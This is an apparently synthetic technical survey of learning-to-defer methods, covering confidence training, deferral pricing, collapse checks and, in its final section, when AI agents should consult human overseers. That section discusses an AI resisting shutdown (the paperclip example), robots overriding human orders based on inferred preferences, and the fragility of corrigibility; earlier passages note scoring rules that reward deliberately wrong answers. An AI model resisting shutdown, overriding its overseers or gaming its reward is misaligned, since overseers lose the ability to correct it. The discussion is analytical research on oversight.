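Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* does. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, c. Its score is

α · [right] + 1 − ([right] − c)²

where the bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and α is the weight on being right. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a *proper* scoring rule, which means that an accurate report earns the most on average. The threshold of λ/(1 + λ) applies only after training.

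If the model has probability q of being right and reports confidence c, the slope of its expected score with respect to c is 2 · (q − c). For a hard question with q = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the slope is −1.4. The slope becomes small only when c is close to q. The model never stops answering, so training keeps getting information from every question.

A penalty for drifting from the original report has little effect here. With a quadratic penalty and a β of 0.01, the reported confidence for this question would settle at 0.2035 instead of 0.2.

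Training on the Brier score alone would reward a model for deliberately giving bad answers to hard questions. A model that is right with probability q and reports that confidence accurately earns 1 − q + q² on average. It earns 0.79 if it is right 30% of the time, but 1 if it is always wrong and says so. Adding a reward of α for each right answer makes the slope of the average reward with respect to q equal to α − 1 + 2q. When α is 1, the slope is positive except at q = 0, where it is zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an α above 1 and used 2.

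*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses the same kind of score with α at 1, and proves that the best policy still gives the answer most likely to be right. The weaker slope near zero didn't prevent good results. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions with supporting text, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be right. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the average gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only to be right and 0.40 for the original model.

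That paper left out the KL penalty, so its experiments don't test whether the method works with one. It also shows that not every proper scoring rule is safe. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports that chance accurately earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

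A rule can also lose its benefit if part of it is flat. Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the deployment threshold the same score, so the gradient there was zero. In one simulation with a threshold of 0.750, the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499.

With the original Brier score and a clear signal of difficulty, the simulated model answered 44% of questions, close to the best possible 47%, while a model trained with the option to abstain answered none. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7B model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%.

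In these runs, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, estimated the model's confidence from the question. Che and colleagues think the probe limited the results more than the training method did. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model instead states its confidence in words after reasoning, and a right answer on HotpotQA had a 69% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one. With a linear probe on a model trained only for accuracy, the chance was 55%, barely better than random.

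Zhang and colleagues tested an even simpler version of the repair. They trained models only to answer correctly, then fitted a separate confidence estimator and set its threshold so that these models answered the same share of questions as models that had learned to abstain. With a probe as the estimator, the share of wrong answers was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than with TruthRL, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning.

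TruthRL's main advantage was better answers rather than better abstaining. About 84% of the questions its models refused were ones the original model would have got wrong. When a strong confidence estimator chose which of the original model's answers to withhold, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong.

The lower error rate came mostly from one model, though. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, training for accuracy and applying a threshold afterward gave an error rate 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, this method's error rate was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's on average. But changing how often a model trained this way answers takes only a new threshold, while a TruthRL model has to be retrained, and retraining barely changed how often it answered.

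## How should the price of deferral be set, and how is a collapse detected?

A policy of always deferring or never deferring can be correct at one deferral fee and a collapse at another, so anyone checking for a collapse first needs the right fee. That fee is the cost of one review divided by the cost of one error, as in Chow's rule.

### From dollars to a fee

A hospital usually knows what a review costs, but the cost of an error is harder to pin down. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define it as the most an organization would pay to avoid one error. They estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice suits. A suit costs about $500,000, a doctor faces one for every 100,000 diagnoses, two-thirds of suits involve a genuine error, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. That makes one justified suit for every 1,500 errors, or $333 per error. (The paper also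 gives the figure as about $1,000, three times what its formula yields.)

Suppose a second opinion costs $40 in specialist time and delays the diagnosis by 20 minutes, and the hospital values each minute at $1. The review then costs $60, so the fee is 60/333, or 0.18. The table applies this fee to the earlier three-group example, where the gains from deferring are −0.05 on easy cases, 0.15 on medium ones and 0.35 on hard ones.

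| Cost of an error | Fee for a $60 review | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below $171 | Above 0.35 | Never defer |
| $171 to $400 | 0.15 to 0.35 | Defer hard cases |
| Above $400 | Below 0.15 | Defer medium and hard cases |

The hospital only needs to know which row applies, not the exact cost of an error. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of costs because the best choice often stays the same across much of it. Here, however, the choice between $333 and $1,000 matters. Malpractice payouts leave out the harm to patients who never sue, which is a reason to prefer the bottom row.

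The $60 shouldn't include the cost of the specialist's mistakes, because the deferral rule already subtracts the specialist's chance of error. Counting mistakes twice would make the system defer too little.

A single cost per error is too crude when some mistakes are much worse than others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies applications for bank accounts. In its main setting, rejecting an honest applicant costs 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudster. Accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost, 0.054 missed frauds, when the chance of fraud is 5.4%. Even an infallible reviewer can't be expected to save more than that on one application, so never deferring is best at any fee above 0.054. If both mistakes cost the same, the limit would be 0.5.

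When the expert is another language model, the fee is often close to zero. A two-cent call has a fee of 0.0002 if an error costs $100. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a large one when its confidence is low. On hard math problems, using the large model for everything was usually better once an error cost as little as $0.10. However, a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B beat the large model alone at error costs of up to $10,000. Always deferring is therefore often justified when errors are expensive, but selective deferral can still be worthwhile if the uncertainty signal is good enough.

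### Overconfidence works like a higher fee

The deferral rule compares the fee with estimated errors, so a mistake in the estimates has the same effect as a mistake in the fee. Let s be the system's true chance of error on a case, e the expert's, and c the fee. If the system underestimates its own chance of error by d, it defers when

(s − d) − e > c, which is the same as s − e > c + d.

Overconfidence of d therefore has the same effect as raising the fee by d. In the three-group example, where the fee is 0.20, a system that is overconfident by 0.20 acts as if the fee were 0.40 and never defers. Overestimating the expert's accuracy by d has the same effect as lowering the fee by d.

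A developer could restore the right decisions in the overconfident system by cutting the fee to zero. But if an update later corrects the model's confidence and nobody changes the fee back, the system defers the medium cases too, and the cost per case at the true fee rises from 0.16 to 0.175. Developers therefore need to check the fee and the confidence estimates together whenever either changes.

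Changing the fee also works only if the overconfidence is about the same on every case. Suppose the model estimates its chance of error on hard cases as 0.10 when the true chance is 0.45, and its other estimates are right. Its estimated gains from deferring are then −0.05 on easy cases, 0.15 on medium cases and 0 on hard cases, so no fee makes it defer the hard cases without also deferring the medium ones. It has to learn better estimates, for example from how often its answers were right at each level of confidence.

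Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured such errors in two small Qwen models. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. When all 20 answers agreed on a question from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the confidence was 1. The larger model was right on 79% of those questions and the smaller one on 68%, so they were overconfident by 0.21 and 0.32. At a fee of 0.25, with an infallible expert and no waiting, the smaller model's unanimous answers would be worth reviewing, but a system that treated the score as the probability of being right would never send them for review.

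Saketos and colleagues simulated a policy that treated the score as the models' real accuracy. On MedMCQA, its excess cost over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of their best method, which learned the real accuracy from expert feedback. Trusting the score did far less harm on two sets of math problems, where the score predicted accuracy better.

### A fixed price or a fixed budget

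Many organizations can't say what an error costs but know how many reviews they can afford. They can set a budget, B, for the share of cases the system may defer. A standard way to find the best policy within a budget is to minimize

average error + λ · (deferral rate − B)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a charge for each deferral. For a given λ, the best policy defers the cases whose gain is above λ. The budget therefore implies a price, equal to the number of errors that one more review would prevent. Leaving out the fee, a 10% budget in the three-group example implies a price of 0.35, because an extra review would go to a hard case.

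A 30% budget implies a price of 0.15, but that price alone doesn't produce a 30% deferral rate. The system defers only the hard cases (20% of all cases) when the price is just above 0.15, and all the medium cases too (50% in total) when it is just below. To use the whole budget, it should defer every hard case and a random third of the medium ones. In Franc and colleagues' general formula for a coverage target, the chance of answering a case exactly at the cut-off is the coverage still needed divided by the share of cases at the cut-off, here (0.70 − 0.50)/0.30, or two-thirds.

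Without randomizing, the best policy under this budget defers the hard cases and leaves a third of the budget unused, which prevents 7 errors per 100 cases, compared with 8.5 with randomizing. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that finding the best non-random policy under a budget is NP-hard in general. As in the knapsack problem, each type of case takes up a different share of the budget, and the system must defer all cases of a type or none. Randomly deferring only some cases of a type removes this difficulty, but two patients with identical scans may then get different treatment, which a hospital might find hard to defend.

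Bunched gains cause nearly the same problem as ties. In the earlier example, where gains are bunched around 0.10, deferring half the cases requires a price of exactly 0.10. A price of 0.08 defers 84% of cases, and a price of 0.12 defers 16%.

Ranking avoids the need for such a precise price, because the system sorts a batch of cases by estimated gain and defers the top half. Overconfidence that is the same on every case doesn't matter, because it leaves the order unchanged. But ranking guarantees only the deferral rate. If the estimated gains are mostly noise, the system will still defer exactly half the cases, but it will choose them almost at random.

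The price of deferral can also be adjusted during training. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower and an upper limit on deferral, each with its own multiplier. One multiplier rises when the system defers too often, and the other when it defers too rarely. Deferral limits of 55% and 65%, for example, give a coverage of about 40%. This guards against both extremes, whereas SelectiveNet's penalty applied only when coverage was too low. However, the lower limit forces the system to defer even if the expert has nothing to add.

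### When reviewers have limited time

If one expert outperforms the model and every other expert on every case, and there is no fee for deferring, the best case-by-case policy sends every case to that expert. Alves and colleagues point out that no real team could work this way. The policy is optimal for its objective, but the objective doesn't account for the expert's limited time.

DeCCaF estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once within each expert's workload limit. Assigning cases one by one can use up the best expert's time on cases that someone else would handle nearly as well. Suppose Ann and Ben each have time for one scan. Ann has a 0.95 chance of being right on the first scan and 0.90 on the second, while Ben has 0.90 and 0.60. Giving Ann the first scan and Ben the second yields an average of 1.55 right answers, and swapping them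 raises it to 1.80.

In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the total penalty for mistakes by 8.4% on average. But the tests fixed how many cases each analyst and the model received, so they show that who gets which case matters but don't show how often to defer. In the settings where false alarms were penalized least, the estimates of the analysts' accuracy ranked cases worse than chance.

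A budget can also limit expert queries during training. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, note that standard methods need every expert's answer to every training example. Their method queries at most one expert per example, and is more likely to do so when the deferral rules that still fit the data disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. This reduces the queries needed to learn when to defer, but doesn't limit how often the finished system defers.

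When deferred cases wait in a queue, the right price changes from minute to minute. Saketos and colleagues proved that the best policy defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the fee plus the extra waiting that one more case will cause. In their main simulations, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25, each waiting case cost 0.03 per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. From their formulas, the price of deferring the last case of the day, with b cases already waiting, is

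0.25 + (0.03/0.35) · (b + 0.65)

or 0.31 with nobody waiting, 0.56 with three cases waiting and 0.91 with seven. Earlier in the day, the price also includes the delay to cases that arrive later. With these costs, the hard cases in the three-group example, with a gain of 0.35, are worth deferring only if the queue is empty. A system that defers nothing during a busy hour may be following the best policy.

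Each deferral can also make the expert less accurate on later cases. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one expert starts at 90% accuracy, improves to 100% after warming up, and then tires and falls toward 70%. The price of an early deferral should include the mistakes it will cause later, much as it would include the delay it adds for later cases in a queue.

Saketos and colleagues' system learns only from deferred cases, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. If its first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, it may stop deferring such cases and never get the feedback that would show it is often wrong. A version that relied on simple averages failed this way. They instead use a cautiously low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews come in, so the system keeps deferring unfamiliar kinds of cases until it has enough evidence. The experts in their study are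 always right, but real feedback would be noisier.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social media platforms, where human moderators see only the posts an algorithm selects. The paper argues that the usual fixed thresholds also ignore uncertainty in the algorithm's estimates and changes in the number of posts and available moderators.

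### When a price goes out of date

Suppose a new model halves the error rate in every group of the three-group example. The gains from deferring fall to −0.075, 0.025 and 0.125, all below the fee of 0.20, so the system stops deferring. If the fee reflects the real costs of reviews and errors, it should stop. But if the designer chose 0.20 because it gave a deferral rate of 20% with the old model, the fee is out of date.

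A 20% budget would still send the hard cases to the expert. Those 20 reviews per 100 cases used to prevent 7 errors, but they now prevent 2.5 and cost as much as 4, so the system would do better without them. The waste depends on how often deferring gains nothing. Ties between cheap and expensive models are very common in RouterBench, but Lai and colleagues found near-ties on only 14.2% of questions in another collection, MixInstruct, so routers there had fewer chances to overpay.

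The costs may change as well. If people trust the better model with more serious cases and an error becomes twice as costly, the fee falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the hard cases are worth deferring again. A router can also become outdated while the fee is still correct. If it still uses the old model's error rates, it will keep deferring the hard cases at a fee of 0.20. Moslem and Kelleher list this among the main ways routers fail, along with changes in the questions people ask.

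An expert's accuracy changes much faster than a model's. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. For healthy women's scans, this drop is equivalent to raising the deferral fee by 0.11 within a few hours. To track these changes, the paper gives the deferral rule a record of the expert's recent results. In use, the record gets a new result only when the system defers a case, and otherwise repeats the last one. If the system stops deferring after an expert's mistake, it may get no new results to show that the expert has recovered.

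### Checking for a collapse

Once a developer has set a defensible price for deferral, they can check whether a policy of always or never deferring is a mistake. The checks work best on new cases that have the model's answer, the expert's answer and a separately established correct answer.

The developer should first compare the cost of the trained policy with the costs of always deferring and never deferring, all at the same fee. A trained policy that does much worse than one of these constant policies has failed. Beating both isn't enough, because a simple rule may do better still. The trained routers in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* did better than the baseline method, which solved 56.3% of tasks, but worse than a simple rule. If the trained policy is constant, it will tie with one of the two constant policies, and the comparison won't show whether a better selective policy exists.

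The next step is to move the policy's cut-off and plot the combined system's error rate against coverage. Deferring at random gives a straight line between the two constant policies. In the three-group example, the line passes through 17.2% errors at 80% coverage, while deferring the hard cases gives 12%. If the curve dips below the line, the system can identify which cases to defer, and a constant policy probably comes from a bad cut-off, which is easy to change. If the curve follows the line, either training failed or the input has no useful information, and the plot can't show which. The curve can also dip below the line when training has damaged the classifier, so the developer should compare that classifier with one trained without deferral.

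Measuring the deferral rate at a range of fees shows whether the system responds to the fee. If the fee is part of the training loss, this requires retraining at each value. The deferral rate should never rise as the fee increases. A rate that stays at zero even when the fee is zero and the expert is clearly better on some recognizable cases suggests a collapse. A sudden drop from 100% to zero is harder to interpret, because an optimal policy can also drop this way when the gains from deferring are similar across cases.

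A sweep on a single sample can also pick a setting that does well there only by luck. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, repeatedly chose the cheapest router that met limits on errors and coverage in a test sample. On new data, 32% of the chosen routers broke at least one limit, more often the one on coverage. Requiring a margin of 10 percentage points on both limits cut this to 1.8%, but meant accepting a somewhat more expensive router.

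The developer can then check whether the system defers the cases where the expert helps most. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) does this by subtracting the model's accuracy on deferred cases from the expert's. On photographs labeled by people, the difference was 26.5 points when the system deferred 10% of cases, although deferral improved overall accuracy by only about 2.7 points. On chest X-rays, deferral clearly helped male patients, but the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant, so an average can hide a group that benefits little.

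On a set of galaxy images, the estimated gain was negative at coverages below 70%. At 80% and 90% it was 7 and 10 points, but not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral wouldn't improve on full automation. This seems too strong. They ran 665 tests and set a very strict standard for significance, so a real gain at high coverage could easily have failed to reach it. Their measure also excludes the cases the system kept, where the expert might have helped even more. Checking that requires expert answers on a random sample of those cases.

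When nobody has recorded the model's answers on deferred cases, Palomba and colleagues compare accuracy just above and just below the cut-off, where the cases should be nearly alike. Under the best policy, the jump in accuracy at the cut-off equals the fee. A larger jump means the system should defer more. On hate speech, one system had a jump of 35 points at 90% coverage. This method needs many borderline cases on both sides of the cut-off, so it can't be used once a policy always defers or never defers.

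To measure the accuracy of a system that always defers, evaluators have to make it answer. When Che and colleagues forced answers from a model that refused every question, it got nearly all the easy ones right. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) shows that if a classifier always abstains on certain inputs, outsiders can't estimate how accurate it would be without abstaining, because its hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. The classifier must have some chance of answering each input. If it answers a random 5% of the cases it would normally defer, each of those answers can count as 20 in the estimate. A hospital could record these answers without acting on them.

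Forcing a model to answer instead of deferring shows only how well it can classify now. If it began deferring before it had learned to classify, it will answer badly, and always deferring will look justified even though better training would have produced a useful classifier. Comparing it with a model trained only to answer can reveal this problem.

Finally, the developer should repeat training with different random seeds and look at each run separately. If half the runs always defer and half never do, their average deferral rate is 50%, which looks selective. If some runs find a good selective policy and others end up constant, the information needed to defer selectively was available and the constant runs collapsed. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a flawed loss can produce the same collapse every time, as it did in all three of Che and colleagues' main runs.

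## What follows for AI systems that decide when to consult their human overseers?

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending email. Before each action, it can proceed or stop to ask its human overseer. Asking is a form of deferral, so the usual rule applies to any single action: the agent should ask if the harm the answer is expected to prevent outweighs the burden of asking. But overseeing an agent differs in several ways from reading the difficult scans that a model defers.

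Small risks add up over a long task. If each of 100 actions has an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. A system that asks its overseer about every action would need 100 reviews. It could instead ask for approval of a plan, which takes only one review but can't catch mistakes that arise later.

Some mistakes are also much harder to undo than others. Suppose a review costs $2, reversing a bad file edit costs $4, and losing a customer database costs $100,000. As a fraction of the cost of the mistake, the review fee is 0.5 for the edit and 0.00002 for deleting the database. An agent that uses the same fraction for every action will ask far too often about edits or far too rarely about deletions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. An agent that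 asks before 1% of its actions may therefore be choosing well, even though it almost never defers.

Finally, an overseer may want to change the agent's aims. A radiologist and a model share the goal of finding cancer, but an overseer may decide that the agent's task itself was a mistake. The agent may then be wrong about what counts as harm, and it uses that same judgment to decide whether to ask.

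### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth U to a human, but the robot is unsure of U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Its only goal is to maximize the value to the human.

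A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting therefore earns U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Without the human, the robot has to choose between the average value of acting and 0. The gain from waiting is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The gain is never negative, because the human can make a different choice for each value of U and the robot can't.

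Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 with probability 0.1. Acting yields 0.5 on average and waiting yields 0.9, so the gain from waiting is 0.4, the average loss the human prevents. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 1, the human would allow it and the gain would be zero.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever the value of U. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 − 1.3ε, and the gain disappears when ε reaches 31%. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities of harm.

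| Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking a perfect human | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The fee for asking is subtracted from the gain. At a fee of 0.05, asking isn't worthwhile when the chance of harm is 1%, even if the human never makes mistakes. As the robot becomes more certain that the action is good, smaller fees and human error rates are enough to make acting alone the better choice.

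Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived the gain for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) its slope. Then

gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

Waiting earns E[π(U) · U], which equals μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)] when U is normally distributed. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, which earns μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting gives the formula.

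The slope measures how closely the human's approval follows the value of the action. If the human decides at random, the slope is zero and only the negative term remains. If the human approves everything, both terms are zero, so asking achieves nothing and any penalty for asking makes it a net loss.

Their example of a human who shouldn't have the off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to make a better decision.

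Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

### When obedience is costly

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human. The human knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot estimates the human's preferences from past orders, then either obeys or does what it thinks the human would prefer.

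"Should Robots Be Obedient?" studies robots that infer a person's preferences from their orders. It proves that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the human is rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, and in the limit it obeys only the orders that are best for the human. When the human erred more often, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying but took longer to learn, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of preferences.

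This result depends on the robot having a good model of what people might want. Suppose a user cares about price, comfort and noise, but the robot's model includes only price and comfort. The robot may treat a request for a quieter, more expensive room as a mistake and override it. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made robots more obedient, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

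Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to detect missing features. Some set of preferences can nearly always explain a single order, so one type of robot should agree with almost any order if it considers that order alone. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it can explain on their own. If it can't explain nearly all of them, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

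Carey raised a broader objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework in which a robot learns a human's goals while helping to achieve them. An early AI system may contain errors, and people need to be able to redirect it anyway. According to *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, rather than on all of the system's beliefs and goals being right.

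Uncertainty leads an AI to accept correction only if the AI is uncertain about the thing that needs correcting. A dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. When people try to shut it down, it resists, because a shutdown would prevent the paperclips. It might gain from asking about the color, but no answer would make it give up on paperclips.

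*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) showed that small changes to the game can also stop an agent from deferring, such as repeating the game, letting the human make mistakes, or attaching a penalty to feedback. All of these conditions are normal for a deployed agent.

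One response is to treat obeying a stop command differently from asking for help. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the usual single reward with five separate ones and ranks deference above success at the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh deference. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even when the agent has learned each reward with some error.

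An agent that always stops when told follows a constant policy, and it may estimate that stopping selectively would be better. That estimate is poor evidence that the policy has collapsed, because it may contain the very error the overseer is trying to correct. An agent that had to ask before every action, however, would save its overseer little work, so the decision to ask still needs a penalty.

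### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, an agent has code that would delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

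| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human refuses on the first and approves on the second, for an average result of 1. The best policy is to run the older code without asking and ask only about the newer code. This earns 1.75, so selective deferral beats always asking even when the human is perfectly rational and there is no penalty for asking.

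If the agent could tell the human which code it had, the human could make every decision correctly and earn 2. A good request therefore includes what the agent knows. Garber and colleagues proved that if either party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. But giving the human only somewhat more information, or letting the agent send only a limited message, can make the best policy defer less often.

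### How language models decide when to ask

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on records of human decisions. The four main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two movies a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

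Most prompts included a hint of known accuracy, such as the statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By comparing hints of different accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table converts that threshold into the cost of an error using Chow's rule.

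| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |

The two Qwen models' thresholds differ by 25 percentage points, and the two GPT-5 models' by 38. Model size doesn't explain these gaps, because the larger model is more cautious in the Qwen pair but less cautious in the GPT-5 pair. These prompts didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaces one model with another from the same family could unintentionally change its deferral rate a lot.

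None of the models collapsed on the main tasks, since all escalated less as the hints became more accurate. On a fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, the six models escalated 68% to 98% of cases when given hints. Their predictions were right only 61% to 70% of the time. If one error were as bad as four reviews, acting without review would require 75% accuracy, so escalating nearly everything could be justified.

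DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy by removing the hints and comparing the new escalation rates with the earlier ones. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. However, it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some groups of loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some groups of comments, so no single change to the fee could correct both errors.

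They then tried several remedies. The table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower penalty, according to the hint's accuracy, when an error carried the same penalty as four reviews.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

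The comparison leaves out the scores for always and never escalating, so it doesn't show how much of this a constant policy could achieve.

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost of acting. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the movie task, which wasn't in its training data. Without the hint, it chose correctly about 84% of the time, and only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost as much as four reviews. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but the training hadn't taught it to estimate its accuracy, so it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

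### Asking partway through a task

An agent can also realize that it needs help after it has started. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes a method called Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small "junior" model keeps updating its estimated chance of success, b, as it writes an answer. If the stronger "senior" model is right with probability q, escalating costs γ and an error costs L, then at the end of the answer the junior should escalate when

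b < q − γ/L

This is the usual deferral rule, rearranged. Earlier in the answer, the work required by the remaining steps raises the threshold, while the chance to learn more by continuing lowers it.

The method depends on b being accurate, and a better decision rule can't help an agent that is confidently wrong. Shaikh proved that, if the choice is between escalating now and finishing alone, errors in b add at most L times their average size to the expected cost.

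In a simulation with artificial signals, the senior was right 90% of the time and the junior 60%. A simple rule that compared escalating now with finishing alone escalated 62% of cases at the first step, before the junior had learned much about them, and 68% overall, with 93.4% accuracy. A rule that also counted the value of waiting for more evidence escalated only 40% and reached 96.0% accuracy. Agents can therefore escalate too often because they ignore the evidence they would gain by waiting. For a real agent, though, waiting is safe only if the agent can undo whatever it does in the meantime.

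The simulation also included failures that looked like successes. When these made up 30% of the junior's failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate fell too, from 47% to 37%, even though the junior needed more help.

Shaikh's one test on real models used 257 programming tasks. The junior, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solved 62.3% of them, and the senior, the 7B version, solved 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the junior handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated about as many tokens as the junior alone. Deciding only after the junior had finished took 1.41 times as many tokens for nearly the same accuracy. These comparisons count tokens from both models equally, so they understate the compute that escalating takes.

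The estimates were informative but far from perfect. Early in the answer, a task the junior would solve had a 51% chance of receiving a higher estimate than one it would fail, and this rose to 76% by the end. Stopping early therefore saves tokens but relies on weaker evidence. The test also didn't use the full rule from the simulation, and it didn't measure how people respond to requests for help, since no human took part.

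### The overseer's attention

Data on people and deployed agents come mainly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. Claude, the same model that runs Claude Code, classified these reasons, and the data don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

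New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9%. This could mean that experienced users replace approval with monitoring, or that they attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people approve carelessly. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because a plan gives them a real choice to think about.

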